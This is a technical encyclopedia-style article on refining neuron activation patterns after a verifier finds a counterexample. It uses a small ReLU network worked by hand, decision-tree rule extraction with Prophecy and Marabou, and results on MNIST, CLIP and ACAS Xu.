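# Counterexample-guided refinement of neuron constraints in neural network verification

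## Networks, verifiers and activation patterns

Counterexample-guided refinement of neuron constraints repairs a false rule about a neural network. The rule is that the network gives a certain output whenever specific internal neurons are on and specific others are off. It holds for every example in a data set, but a verifier, a program that checks such rules for all possible inputs at once, finds an input that breaks it. The refinement then adds neurons to the rule's condition, so that fewer inputs meet it, and runs the verifier again.

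Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) describe the procedure in one paragraph of *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, a paper on extracting rules from networks. They learn the rules with decision trees, which split the data by the status of one neuron at a time, and refine a rule when it fails its check.

### ReLU networks and neuron status

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function to the result. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces all others with zero. The output layer computes a score for each class as another weighted sum, without the ReLU. The class with the highest score is normally the prediction.

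A neuron is on for a given input if its output is greater than zero, and off if its output equals zero. The signature of an input is the on or off status it gives every neuron in one layer or in the whole network. Conventions differ when the sum entering the activation function is exactly zero. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) counts the neuron as on, while Gopinath and colleagues count it as off. The neuron's output is zero either way, but the choice of convention can change a verifier's answer.

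The 2019 paper carries a tiny network through all its explanations, with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, two outputs and no biases:

- N11 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- N12 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- N21 = ReLU(0.5·N11 − 0.2·N12)
- N22 = ReLU(−0.5·N11 + 0.1·N12)
- y1 = N21 − N22
- y2 = −y1

The output behaviour that one wants to guarantee is the postcondition. For this network it is y1 > y2: class 1 wins outright.

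For the input (1, −1), the sums in the first layer are 1 − (−1) = 2 and 1 + (−1) = 0, so N11 = 2 and N12 = 0. The sums in the second layer are 0.5·2 − 0.2·0 = 1 and −0.5·2 + 0.1·0 = −1, so N21 = 1 and N22 = 0. That makes y1 = 1 and y2 = −1, and the postcondition holds. The signature of (1, −1) is N11 on, N12 off, N21 on, N22 off.

Some other inputs violate the postcondition. At (4, 3), N11 is 1 and N12 is 7, the second layer's sums are −0.9 and 0.2, and class 2 wins by 0.2 to −0.2. At (2, 1), both second-layer neurons are off and both scores are zero. This tie is also a violation because the postcondition requires a strict win.

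### Patterns and the verifier's query

A pattern is a list of neurons with the status each must have. Neurons not on the list are free. An input follows the pattern if every listed neuron has its listed status when the network runs on that input. Write σ(X) for "X follows the pattern", F(X) for the network's output and P for the postcondition. The claim is then:

for all X: σ(X) ⇒ P(F(X))

The claim is only a candidate property until someone proves it. Running the network on a thousand inputs that follow the pattern checks only those inputs, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives this limitation as the reason for formal verification. "All X" usually means all inputs in a stated region, such as images whose pixel values lie in the legal range, and a proof holds only inside that region.

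Verifiers work on the claim turned inside out. They receive this query:

is there an X such that σ(X) holds and P(F(X)) fails?

If the answer is "unsatisfiable", no such input exists and the claim is proved. If it is "satisfiable", the verifier returns such an input as a counterexample. Often the verifier runs out of time or stops without an answer, which leaves the claim undecided. The field's annual contest gives ten points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, none for a timeout and minus 150 for a wrong answer, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

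For the pattern {N11 on, N12 off} in the small network, the query is whether any (x1, x2) has x1 − x2 > 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and y2 ≥ y1. Since N12 is zero and N11 is positive, N21 = 0.5·N11 and N22 = ReLU(−0.5·N11) = 0. Hence y1 = 0.5·N11 > 0 > y2 for all of the infinitely many inputs that follow the pattern, and the query is unsatisfiable. Without the constraint on N12, the query is satisfiable, because at (4, 3) N11 is on and class 2 scores higher.

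This kind of reasoning is harder for larger networks because every neuron whose status is open doubles the number of cases. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) states that, in the worst case, the number of cases an exact verifier must distinguish in a ReLU network with U open neurons grows as 2 to the power U. Once every status is settled, the network reduces to an affine map (for each output, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant), and the remaining problem is easy. Gopinath and colleagues encountered the harder problem, with statuses still open, in a 300-neuron network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The verifier Reluplex timed out after 12 hours on one of the network's safety properties.

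Activation patterns can reduce the number of cases a verifier must check, because each listed neuron has a known status. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) force a neuron on in the verifier Marabou by replacing its ReLU constraint with two linear constraints, which require the output to equal the weighted sum and the sum to be at least zero. If the neuron's status was open before, this halves the worst-case number of cases.

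Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the common language for verification queries, allowed conditions only on a network's inputs and outputs, and Gopinath and colleagues had to modify Reluplex to constrain hidden values. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds a declaration for hidden values, so N11 can now be used in a query as directly as x1.

### The regions that patterns cut out

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The inputs that match a pattern may or may not form a convex region, depending on which neurons the pattern leaves unconstrained.

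An activation pattern defines a single convex region of inputs if, for each neuron it lists, it also lists every neuron that feeds into that one, directly or through other layers. A pattern that fixes all neurons up to some layer is one example. Gopinath and colleagues prove this by induction over the depth of the neurons. In the first hidden layer, each neuron's weighted sum is linear in the inputs, up to a constant. For example, "N11 on" means x1 − x2 > 0 and "N12 off" means x1 + x2 ≤ 0, which together define a wedge. Deeper neurons take sums over ReLU outputs, which are generally only piecewise linear in the inputs. When the pattern fixes the neurons in the first layer that feed into a second-layer neuron, each off neuron contributes zero and each on neuron contributes its weighted sum, so the second-layer sum is linear too. The same holds in each later layer. Each listed neuron therefore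 adds one linear inequality, W·X + b > 0 if it is on and W·X + b ≤ 0 if it is off, where the network's weights and biases determine W and b. Any set of linear inequalities defines a single convex region.

A layer pattern specifies the statuses of neurons in one layer and leaves the earlier layers unconstrained. If k earlier neurons feed into them, those k neurons have 2^k possible combinations of statuses. Each combination gives a convex set of inputs, possibly empty, that satisfy the pattern, and the layer pattern covers the union of these sets.

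The pattern {N21 on, N22 off} allows four combinations of first-layer states, but two are empty because N21 cannot be on while N11 is off. The other two are the wedge described earlier and a second wedge, where x1 + x2 > 0 and x2 < (3/7)x1. Their union happens to be convex. The region for {N21 off} is not convex, because (−4, −3) and (8, 4) both follow the pattern, but at their midpoint, (2, 0.5), N21 is 0.25 and therefore on.

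Convex regions are easier to inspect and compute with, but they can be very small. For a digit-recognition network with ten layers of ten neurons, Gopinath and colleagues list a pattern for the digit 9 that fixes all hundred neurons, and only one image in their data follows it. In contrast, 5,333 images follow a layer pattern for the digit 0 over six neurons in layer 7.

### What adding a constraint does

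If we add constraints to a pattern, any input that follows the longer pattern also follows the shorter one. Adding a constraint therefore never makes a true claim false, and it can make a false claim true by excluding the counterexamples, as adding "N12 off" to {N11 on} does. This monotonicity makes strengthening a pattern a sensible response to a counterexample.

A pattern that constrains more neurons can cover fewer inputs. Every input follows the empty pattern, so its claim is that the network always prefers class 1. No input can follow the pattern {N21 on, N22 on}, because N21 on requires 0.5·N11 > 0.2·N12, N22 on requires 0.5·N11 < 0.1·N12, and N12 is never negative. The claim that class 1 wins is therefore true for this pattern, but the claim that class 2 wins would be true as well. A proof alone doesn't show that a pattern is useful.

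Geng and colleagues measured the trade-off on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each digit they built a pattern from the neurons that have the same status for at least a fraction δ of that digit's training images. Lowering δ lets more neurons into the pattern and so makes it stricter. These are their counts for the digit 1, which has 1,135 test images:

| δ | Test images of the digit 1 that follow the pattern | Test images of other digits that follow it |
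|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, the pattern was strict enough to prove that every input following it, anywhere in the input space, is labelled 1. At δ = 1.00, verification ruled out only two of the nine wrong labels, even with inputs restricted to those within 0.2 per pixel of one reference image. Lowering δ from 1.00 to 0.99 excludes 165 test images, about 15% of the digit's total, which seems worthwhile for a proof. The next value in the table, δ = 0.95, excludes 503 more images, though the claim was already proved at 0.99.

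### CEGAR and spurious counterexamples

The phrase "counterexample-guided refinement" has an older meaning that is easily confused with the procedure for patterns. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) presents a method, CEGAR, for checking hardware designs with too many states to search. CEGAR replaces the design with a smaller model that allows everything the design can do and possibly more. A requirement that holds in the model therefore holds in the design, but a failure in the model may come only from the extra behaviour. In the paper's traffic light example, the model merges the green and yellow states into a single state, "go". The real light always returns to red, but the model can stay in "go" forever. When a counterexample comes only from the extra behaviour, CEGAR splits a merged state to remove the counterexample, then checks again.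 *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) applies the idea to networks by merging neurons so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. If the goal is to show that the output never exceeds 4, and the merged network gives 5 on an input where the original gives 3, the merged network is too coarse and the method splits a neuron.

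A counterexample is genuine if the real network violates the claim on that input, and spurious if only the verifier's simplified version does. Running the real network on the returned input distinguishes the two and takes little computation. For a claim about a pattern, a genuine counterexample must follow the pattern as well as violate the postcondition. The small network shows why the pattern must be checked. If a verifier encodes "on" as a sum of at least zero, it accepts (−1, −1) as an input with N11 on, because x1 − x2 is exactly zero there. Both scores are also zero, so the verifier can return (−1, −1) as a counterexample to {N11 on, N12 off}, even though that claim is true. Under the strict definition, N11 is off at that point, so the counterexample arises only from the encoding.

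Roy and colleagues point out that many verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, while the deployed network computes in floating point, which introduces rounding. The 2026 competition re-ran every submitted counterexample in one fixed software environment and required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. Ladner and colleagues explain that the earlier rules tolerated small violations, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both answers could count as correct. Counterexamples whose outputs satisfied the specification only to within 0.0001 still earned points, but the organisers did not use them to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

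CEGAR makes the model more precise without changing the claim, whereas adding neuron constraints narrows the claim about an unchanged network. A genuine counterexample ends the CEGAR loop because it shows that the claim is false. With an activation pattern, a genuine counterexample is instead a reason to exclude some of the covered inputs and try to prove a narrower claim.

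## How a candidate property is learned and checked

A decision tree supplies the patterns that the verifier checks. Gopinath and colleagues introduced this use of trees in 2019 because learning from data needs far fewer verifier calls than searching for a pattern with the verifier. Users of their prototype had to edit its code and start the verifier separately. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a command-line tool of the same name, developed from the prototype, that runs the whole procedure.

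### From signatures to patterns

The learner needs a trained network, one of its layers, a postcondition and a data set. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the network on every input and record which neurons in the layer are on and which are off.
2. Label each input true or false, depending on whether the network's output satisfies the postcondition.
3. Train a decision tree to predict the label from the neuron statuses.
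4. Read each path from the root of the tree to a leaf labelled "true" as a pattern.
5. Discard every impure pattern, meaning one that some input in the data follows while violating the postcondition.
6. Sort the remaining patterns by measured support and send them to the verifier, largest first.

Each node of the tree tests one neuron. The training algorithm picks the neuron whose status best separates the true inputs from the false ones, splits the data by that status and repeats this within each part. Neurons that a path doesn't test stay unconstrained, which tends to keep the patterns short.

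If the postcondition is that the network predicts a certain class, the label can be the predicted class instead of true or false. A single tree then yields patterns for all classes. Prophecy can also label inputs by whether the prediction is correct, or take labels the user has computed elsewhere.

Prophecy's users normally extract patterns from a fully connected layer near the output, where most of the logic behind the decision is already present. But according to the 2019 paper, a layer too close to the output gives uninteresting patterns, because they may do little more than restate the prediction.

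### The running example

Take the small network from the previous section, its first hidden layer, and four inputs:

| Input | N11 | N12 | Is y1 > y2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |

The tree can split on either neuron. A common way to compare splits is Gini impurity, the chance that two inputs drawn at random from a group, with replacement, have different labels. For all four inputs, the impurity is 2 · 3/4 · 1/4 = 0.375. Splitting on N12 leaves one group with two "yes" inputs and another with one of each label, for a weighted average of 0.25. Splitting on N11 separates the labels completely, so the impurity falls to zero and the tree stops splitting.

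The path to the "yes" leaf gives the pattern {N11 on}, with three supporting inputs. It is pure, so it passes the filter and becomes a candidate property: whenever N11 is on, class 1 wins. The claim is false, as (4, 3) shows, but (4, 3) isn't in the data. (The 2019 paper's own version of the table does include it, and there {N11 on} is impure.)

### Numerical thresholds

In 2019 a pattern could only require a neuron to be on or off. Prophecy also accepts conditions of the form "the value of neuron N is at most V" or "at least V". The tree learner chooses V from the data. The old patterns are roughly the special case V = 0.

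Thresholds can separate inputs that have the same signature. They also give the learner many more ways to fit the data, and a threshold at an arbitrary value no longer determines which linear piece of the ReLU applies. For example, a neuron whose output must be at most 5 may still be on or off, so the verifier has to consider both cases.

One threshold rule in the 2025 paper, for the digit 5 in an MNIST network, is an extreme case of using a layer too close to the output. Its twelve conditions apply to the network's last layer, whose ten neurons give the scores for the ten digits. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2202.6 and caps the scores of eight other digits at 1778.3 or lower, so none of those eight can have the highest score. Only 9, with a cap of 2664, could still score higher than 5, so the conditions nearly imply the conclusion by themselves.

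### Why patterns with high support go first

The main reason is that proofs are slow. For ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, Gopinath and colleagues had 384,221 inputs, and learning took about 45 seconds per layer. The trees for layer 5 produced 6,084 patterns. A proof based on the largest pattern took up to five minutes, and at that rate checking all of them would take three weeks.

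Most of those patterns cover too few inputs to justify attempting a proof. The 776 patterns for the advisory "weak left" cover 3,742 inputs in total, an average of fewer than five each. About 109,000 inputs follow the largest pattern for "clear of conflict", so a proof for that pattern covers more of what the network does in practice.

The check is hard in general. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether an extracted rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A violation can be confirmed quickly given the on or off status of every neuron, but no known method always shows quickly that there are no violations. Wurm's rules have conditions on the inputs rather than on neurons, but the hardness carries over because a claim with an empty pattern and a box of allowed inputs is one of those rules.

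High support also makes it less likely that a pattern is pure by luck. Suppose a claim fails for 1% of the inputs that follow its pattern. Five supporting inputs drawn at random would all satisfy the claim 95% of the time, but 300 would do so only 5% of the time. In Prophecy, Gopinath and colleagues select the rule with the highest support for each label, reasoning that it has the best chance of passing the formal check.

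Newer work on images offers some evidence for this. In *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026) extracted pure threshold rules from an MNIST network and joined the ten with the highest support by "or". For the digit 7, the top rule alone was right for every test image that satisfied it and covered 51.17% of the sevens. All ten together covered 82.30%, with 98.14% precision. These figures imply that the other nine rules were right only about 95% of the time on the images they added.

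Still, support is only a heuristic. A bigger region has more room for a counterexample, and a single one refutes the claim. In the running example, the candidate with three supporting inputs is false. The other leaf of the tree gives the rule that class 1 does not win when N11 is off. This rule has only one supporting input, but it is true everywhere because N21 is zero whenever N11 is zero, so y1 = −N22 can't exceed y2 = N22.

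### Purity on the data and truth

In the small network, a false rule can easily look pure. Because the network has no biases, the winning class depends only on the direction of the input. The inputs with N11 on fill a half-plane, an angle of 180 degrees. In that half-plane, class 1 fails to win where x2 lies between (3/7)x1 and x1, a wedge of about 22 degrees. Three inputs with random directions in the half-plane all miss this wedge about two times in three.

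A second problem arises in large networks because the learner measures purity on the same inputs it used to choose its conditions. The more neurons it can choose from, the easier it is to find some that separate the labels by coincidence. The 2025 experiment with CLIP is a good example.

CLIP is a model from OpenAI that matches images with captions. It can classify an image without further training by choosing the most similar caption from a list. Gopinath and colleagues applied it to 5,173 pictures of cars and trucks, and it classified 98.12% of them correctly. They looked for rules that predict whether CLIP classifies an image correctly, using 400 correctly classified images and 97 misclassified ones. For each image they recorded 263,168 values from the 18th layer of the image encoder.

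The table shows the two CLIP rules and three MNIST rules from the same paper. All five have a training precision of 100%. Precision is the share of inputs meeting a rule's condition that also satisfy its conclusion. Test precision is measured on data the learner has not seen.

| Data and conclusion of the rule | Conditions | Supporting inputs | Test precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: correctly classified as 5 | 12 thresholds | 4,332 | 100% |
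| MNIST: correctly classified as 2 | 15 on/off statuses | 917 | 94.66% |
| MNIST: misclassified | 7 thresholds | 54 | 80% |
| CLIP: correctly classified | 6 thresholds | 277 | 66.99% |
| CLIP: misclassified | 3 thresholds | 21 | 36.36% |

The CLIP rules performed about as well as chance. The published precision and recall figures imply that the test set had 149 images, 100 of them correctly classified. The rule for correct classification applied to 103 test images and was right for 69 (67.0%). Picking images at random would have done just as well, because 67.1% of all the test images were correctly classified. The rule for misclassification applied to 11 images and was right for four, when random picks would be right for between three and four on average. The paper describes the rules as showing potential, but these results don't support that.

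A variant with four labels, which also distinguished cars from trucks, did better. Its rules for correctly classified cars and trucks had test precisions of 59.09% and 58.70%, respectively, and each group made up about a third of the test set. Some of that gain may come simply from recognising the vehicle.

If someone had written the six conditions before seeing any images, 277 successes out of 277 would make a failure rate above about 1% implausible. The actual rate was 33%, so luck with a fixed rule can't explain the failure. The learner had 263,168 neurons to choose from and only 348 training images, as the same figures imply. The MNIST rules came from layers of 32 and 10 neurons and 60,000 training images.

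Even the better MNIST rules are not all true. About one in nineteen test images that meet the condition of the rule for the digit 2 violates its conclusion, so no verifier could prove that the rule guarantees correct classification. The rule for the digit 5 has a perfect test score, but it could still fail on other images. The CLIP rules were only tested on data, and the paper reports no attempt to prove them.

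The same contrast appears in a related method, feature-guided analysis, whose rules predict whether an image contains a feature people can recognise. In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) adapted Prophecy's code to repeat this work on new data. Their pure rules had an average test precision of 99.63% on MNIST. For comparison, they list earlier experiments by others, which averaged 76.65% on 450 runway images, where one rule scored 0%, and 74.25% on 4,000 driving images. High test precision on MNIST is therefore weak evidence of high precision on other datasets.

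Rule extraction from neurons has continued in 2026, with more attention to language models:

- *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) applies the tree learner C5.0 layer by layer. It explains a threshold on one neuron through thresholds in the layer before, and writes the result as a logic program.
- *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) first looks for neurons that influence a model's decision, then learns a rule for when intervening on such a neuron flips the decision. This tests cause and effect, which a decision tree over recorded activations does not.
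- *J-Miner* (2026) translates internal states of a language model into the presence or absence of certain vocabulary items and fits a Boolean rule that imitates the model's classifications.

### Encoding the claim for a verifier

The solver that Gopinath and colleagues used in 2019 comes from *Reluplex* (2017). It decides whether a set of linear constraints over real numbers, combined with ReLU constraints, has a solution. A network can be written in this form, with variables for its inputs, neurons and outputs. The 2019 team's modification, mentioned earlier, lets a query constrain the neuron variables as well.

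Prophecy uses Marabou, which began as a re-implementation of Reluplex. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*, describe an encoding that makes neuron constraints particularly simple. For a neuron with weighted sum z and output y = ReLU(z), it amounts to an extra variable a = y − z. Both y and a are always at least zero. The neuron's status then becomes an upper bound on a single variable:

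- on: a ≤ 0, which forces y = z
- off: y ≤ 0, which forces y = 0

As in the earlier encoding, "on" includes the boundary case z = 0. Marabou makes the same changes when it splits a neuron into two cases during its own search. A numerical threshold is also just a bound on y.

On its first attempt, Prophecy bounds each neuron in the layer, and each network input, by the smallest and largest values it takes on the supporting inputs. The query therefore covers a box around the data and may leave out other inputs that follow the pattern.

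Checking the postcondition takes more than one query when there are several classes. "Class c wins" means that c beats every other class, so its negation is that at least one other class ties with c or beats it. The negation joins these conditions with "or", but each Marabou query joins its constraints with "and". Prophecy therefore runs one query for each other class, which makes nine for a digit and four for an ACAS Xu advisory. The rule is proved only if all the queries are unsatisfiable, and a single genuine counterexample refutes it.

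Separate queries can also give useful partial results. For the digit 2, Marabou ruled out the digits 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3, and the attempt took 20 minutes. For the digit 5, it proved the rule within that digit's box in 15 seconds.

These proofs concern the predicted class, although the learner selected the rules for correct classification. A verifier can't check correctness over all inputs, because nobody has the right answer for every possible image. The same difficulty arises in the 2025 paper with a network that predicts the noise of an airfoil. The learner selected the rule for predictions within 0.192 of the true value. For the proof, Gopinath and colleagues instead required the output to stay within 0.192 of the range of outputs seen among the supporting inputs, which is a weaker claim but one that a solver can check.

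The running example has only one rival, so checking the candidate {N11 on} takes one query. The verifier can return the genuine counterexample (4, 3), which shows that the pattern needs at least one more constraint for the claim to be true.

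## Adding neuron constraints after a counterexample

The counterexample (4, 3) shows that the pattern {N11 on} covers too many inputs. In a paper on property inference first titled *Finding Invariants in Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Taly and colleagues (2019) constrain more neurons in the same layer after such a result. They strengthen a pattern at most twice and drop it if the verifier still can't prove the claim.

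### The 2019 sequence

Suppose the decision tree has produced a pattern over some of the neurons in a layer, and the verifier has found a counterexample. The sequence is then:

1. Unanimity step: find every free neuron in the layer that has the same status for all supporting inputs, and constrain it to that status. Run the verifier on the stronger pattern.
2. Signature step: if that fails, take one supporting input and constrain every neuron in the layer to the status it has for this input. Run the verifier again.
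3. If that fails too, discard the pattern.

The paper doesn't name the steps. It describes the unanimous neurons as those with the same status "for all inputs satisfying the pattern", which must mean all such inputs in the data set. If a neuron had the same status for every possible input that follows the pattern, constraining it would exclude no inputs, and the claim would stay false. Finding the unanimous neurons takes little computation, because the tree learner has already recorded every neuron's status for every input in the data set.

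A counterexample starts the sequence, which continues if verification "fails", but the paper doesn't specify whether this includes a timeout. It also doesn't specify which supporting input to use in the signature step, and this choice can determine whether the refinement succeeds.

Each pattern needs at most three checks, including the one that produced the counterexample. That limit matters when a single check can take minutes or hours. In the 2025 tool Prophecy, Gopinath and colleagues replaced the sequence with one that always ends in a proof, though the proof may cover only a single input.

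### Why the unanimous neurons come first

The unanimity step keeps every supporting input, since each already has the statuses the step adds. The measured support therefore stays the same, while the region of inputs that follow the pattern usually shrinks and may then exclude the counterexamples.

The signature step keeps only the supporting inputs that agree with the chosen one on every neuron in the layer. A layer of 50 neurons has 2^50 possible signatures, so the chosen input may be the only one in the data with its signature. The step can discard far fewer inputs in a narrow layer. For the digit-recognition network mentioned earlier, Gopinath and colleagues list a pattern that fixes all ten neurons of the first layer and still has 3,904 supporting images.

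Even when measured support is unchanged, the unanimity step can exclude inputs that would follow the original pattern but aren't in the data. How many it excludes depends on the number of supporting inputs. Suppose these are n random draws from all the inputs that follow the pattern in practice, and consider one free neuron. The step excludes the next input because of this neuron only if the neuron has one state on all n supporting inputs and the other state on the next input. Each of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely to be the exception, so the probability is at most 1/(n + 1). With m free neurons, the probability of excluding the next input is at most m/(n + 1).

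The bound is less than 0.05% for 48 free neurons and 109,417 supporting inputs, as in the aircraft example below, but 25% for one free neuron and three supporting inputs, as in the small network. It is only a guide, because the tree learner chose the pattern using the same data and real data sets are rarely random samples. Still, it suggests that the unanimity step gives up little when a pattern has high support but could give up a lot when support is low.

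The unanimity step also produces the strongest layer pattern that all the supporting inputs follow. Any such pattern can only constrain neurons on which the inputs agree, and the unanimity step constrains all of those. So if the claim is still false after this step, no other choice of neurons in the layer can make it true without excluding at least one supporting input.

The same reasoning applies to a single input in the signature step. The full layer signature is the strictest layer pattern that the input follows. If the claim fails for that signature, it fails for every pattern in this layer that covers the input.

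The sequence therefore goes from constraints meant to keep all the supporting inputs to constraints meant to keep one, skipping intermediate options that may include a good compromise. In the digit patterns of Geng and colleagues, described earlier, the threshold δ = 1.00 corresponds to constraining the unanimous neurons. Their full proof for the digit 1 needed δ = 0.99, which has no equivalent in the 2019 sequence.

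### Refining {N11 on}

The candidate {N11 on} has three supporting inputs: (0, −1), (1, 0) and (1, −1). N12, the only free neuron in the layer, is on for (1, 0) and off for the other two, so the unanimity step adds no constraint. The input (4, 3) is still a counterexample to the claim.

The result of the signature step depends on which supporting input we pick:

| Pattern | Where it comes from | Supporting inputs kept | Does (4, 3) follow it? | Result |
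|---|---|---|---|---|
| N11 on | decision tree | 3 of 3 | yes | false |
| N11 on | unanimity step | 3 of 3 | yes | false |
| N11 on, N12 off | signature of (0, −1) or (1, −1) | 2 of 3 | no | proved |
| N11 on, N12 on | signature of (1, 0) | 1 of 3 | yes | false, so discard |

With (0, −1) or (1, −1), the sequence reaches {N11 on, N12 off}, the pattern proved at the start. With (1, 0), it reaches a false claim and stops. A random choice among the three inputs would succeed two times in three. If we chose (1, 0), we would discard the pattern even though it has a valid strengthening.

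No first-layer pattern could have kept (1, 0) while excluding (4, 3), because the two inputs have the same first-layer signature. The second layer separates them, with N21 on and N22 off at (1, 0) and the reverse at (4, 3). The pattern {N21 on, N22 off} covers all three supporting inputs, and the network assigns class 1 to every input that follows it. But the 2019 sequence never moves to another layer, so it can't reach this pattern from {N11 on}.

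If (1, 0) had not been in the data, N12 would be off for both remaining supporting inputs, and the unanimity step would add "N12 off". The verifier would then prove the result immediately, with no loss of measured support.

Without the input (1, 0), the tree learner could have split on N12 instead, because either neuron would separate the labels perfectly. The candidate would then be {N12 off}, which is also false because both first-layer neurons are off at (−1, 0) and the scores tie at zero. N11 is on for both supporting inputs, so the unanimity step would add "N11 on" and produce the same proved pattern.

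An extra input on which class 1 wins makes the refinement harder, because another supporting input can only remove neurons from the unanimous set. More data therefore weakens the unanimity step and makes a proof less likely, but a proof that succeeds covers more inputs. In the version without (1, 0), the proved pattern excludes that point even though class 1 wins there, and this loss isn't reflected in the measured support.

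### Why a full layer signature can fail

The pattern {N11 on, N12 on} fixes the status of every neuron in its layer but is still false. A neuron's status only shows whether its output is above zero. The output can vary, and this can switch neurons in later layers on or off.

Consider the straight line from (1, 0) to (4, 3). N11 equals 1 at every point on it, while N12 rises from 1 to 7:

| Input | N11 | N12 | N21 | N22 | y1 | Outcome |
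|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | class 1 wins |
| (1.75, 0.75) | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| (3, 2) | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| (4, 3) | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | class 2 wins |

N21 turns off when N12 reaches 2.5, because its sum is 0.5 − 0.2·N12 along this line. N22 turns on once N12 exceeds 5. The prediction changes even though the first layer's signature stays the same.

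Even if we fix every neuron in the network, the postcondition may not hold everywhere. The outputs become affine functions of the input, which can still vary enough to violate it, depending on what it requires. Suppose it requires class 1 to lead by more than one point. At (1, −1) the lead is 2. At (0.1, −0.1) all four neurons have the same statuses, but the lead is only 0.2, so the postcondition fails.

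Gopinath and colleagues allow for this in a different algorithm, which starts from one input's full network signature and relaxes it. They first check whether the signature alone guarantees the postcondition, and if it doesn't, they add the postcondition to the pattern as constraints on the input. The sequence has no such fallback for a layer pattern and discards the pattern.

The choice of layer affects how many ways the property can still fail. After the last hidden layer, there are no neurons left to switch between active and inactive, so only the values matter. If the pattern is in an earlier layer, each later neuron can still be active or inactive unless the constraints determine its status.

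### Triggering a refinement and guiding it

The counterexample triggers the refinement, but both steps choose their constraints from the supporting inputs alone. We could write down the unanimous neurons, and the signature of any chosen input, before running the verifier. If the verifier had returned (2, 1) instead of (4, 3), we would have tried the same patterns.

As a result, neither step is certain to exclude the counterexample. The unanimity step excludes it only if the counterexample differs from the supporting inputs on at least one unanimous neuron. The signature step excludes it only if the counterexample differs from the chosen input somewhere in the layer. If the old counterexample still follows the new pattern, the new claim is already known to be false, and running the verifier again is unnecessary. We could check for this by comparing the counterexample's signature with the pattern,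 or we could use the signature to choose the neurons.

Ignoring the counterexample matters less than it might seem in the unanimity step. If all the supporting inputs must stay, no choice of neurons in the layer can succeed where this step fails, but using the counterexample could give a shorter pattern. If 40 neurons are unanimous and the counterexample differs on five of them, constraining any one of the five is enough to exclude it. One neuron may not be enough for a proof, because there may be other counterexamples, but constraining all 40 may exclude many inputs unnecessarily.

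Guidance could determine whether the signature step succeeds. In the small network, it would rule out (1, 0), which has the same layer signature as the counterexample, and leave two choices that both work.

CEGAR, the refinement of a simplified network described earlier, normally uses the counterexample more. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes its refinement as "guided by the spurious counter-example".

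The contrast isn't absolute, because *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) considers refinement steps that undo the merging of neurons in reverse order, which doesn't depend on the counterexample. A method can therefore be called counterexample-guided even when the counterexample mainly shows that another round is necessary, which is its only role in the 2019 sequence for patterns.

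The 2019 paper by Gopinath and colleagues suggests two uses for a counterexample's content. One is to add it to the data and learn the tree again. The other, unrelated to refinement, is to treat counterexamples to a pattern as potential adversarial examples, which are inputs that resemble correctly handled ones but get a different prediction. A counterexample shares some neuron statuses with the inputs that support the pattern, so the network processes them alike in that limited sense.

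### The ACAS Xu pattern

The main evidence that the sequence works on a realistic network comes from the aircraft system ACAS Xu. Gopinath and colleagues analysed one of its 45 networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each and chooses the lowest-scoring of five advisories.

The team refined the largest layer-5 pattern for "clear of conflict", the advisory that the aircraft needn't turn. Its support is 109,417 in the text and 109,147 in the table, presumably because of two swapped digits. Both figures are about 28% of the 384,221 inputs. The largest patterns for the same advisory in layers 1 to 4 cover between 25,489 and 51,709 inputs.

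The table has a bigger error in the same row. It gives the 834 layer-5 patterns for "clear of conflict" a total support of 2,237,734, almost six times the number of inputs. Paths in a decision tree don't overlap, so the total can't exceed the number of inputs. The totals for the other four layers lie between 208,136 and 249,771, which suggests an extra digit.

Gopinath and colleagues proved a property based on the large pattern after two refinement steps, within five minutes. They also report that they had to constrain 48 neurons in layer 5. It isn't clear how this number fits with the two steps, because the signature step should fix all 50 neurons. The tree's pattern may already have listed two neurons, with refinement adding the other 48. If 48 was the total, two neurons stayed free and the last step can't have been a full signature.

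The support of 109,417 belongs to the pattern that the tree produced. If the strengthened pattern that was proved is the full signature of one input, the proof could cover far fewer training inputs. The strengthened pattern has a support of at least 195, because the team later proved that every input in a certain region follows it, and that region contains 195 of the training inputs. Its support is therefore somewhere between 195 and about 109,000.

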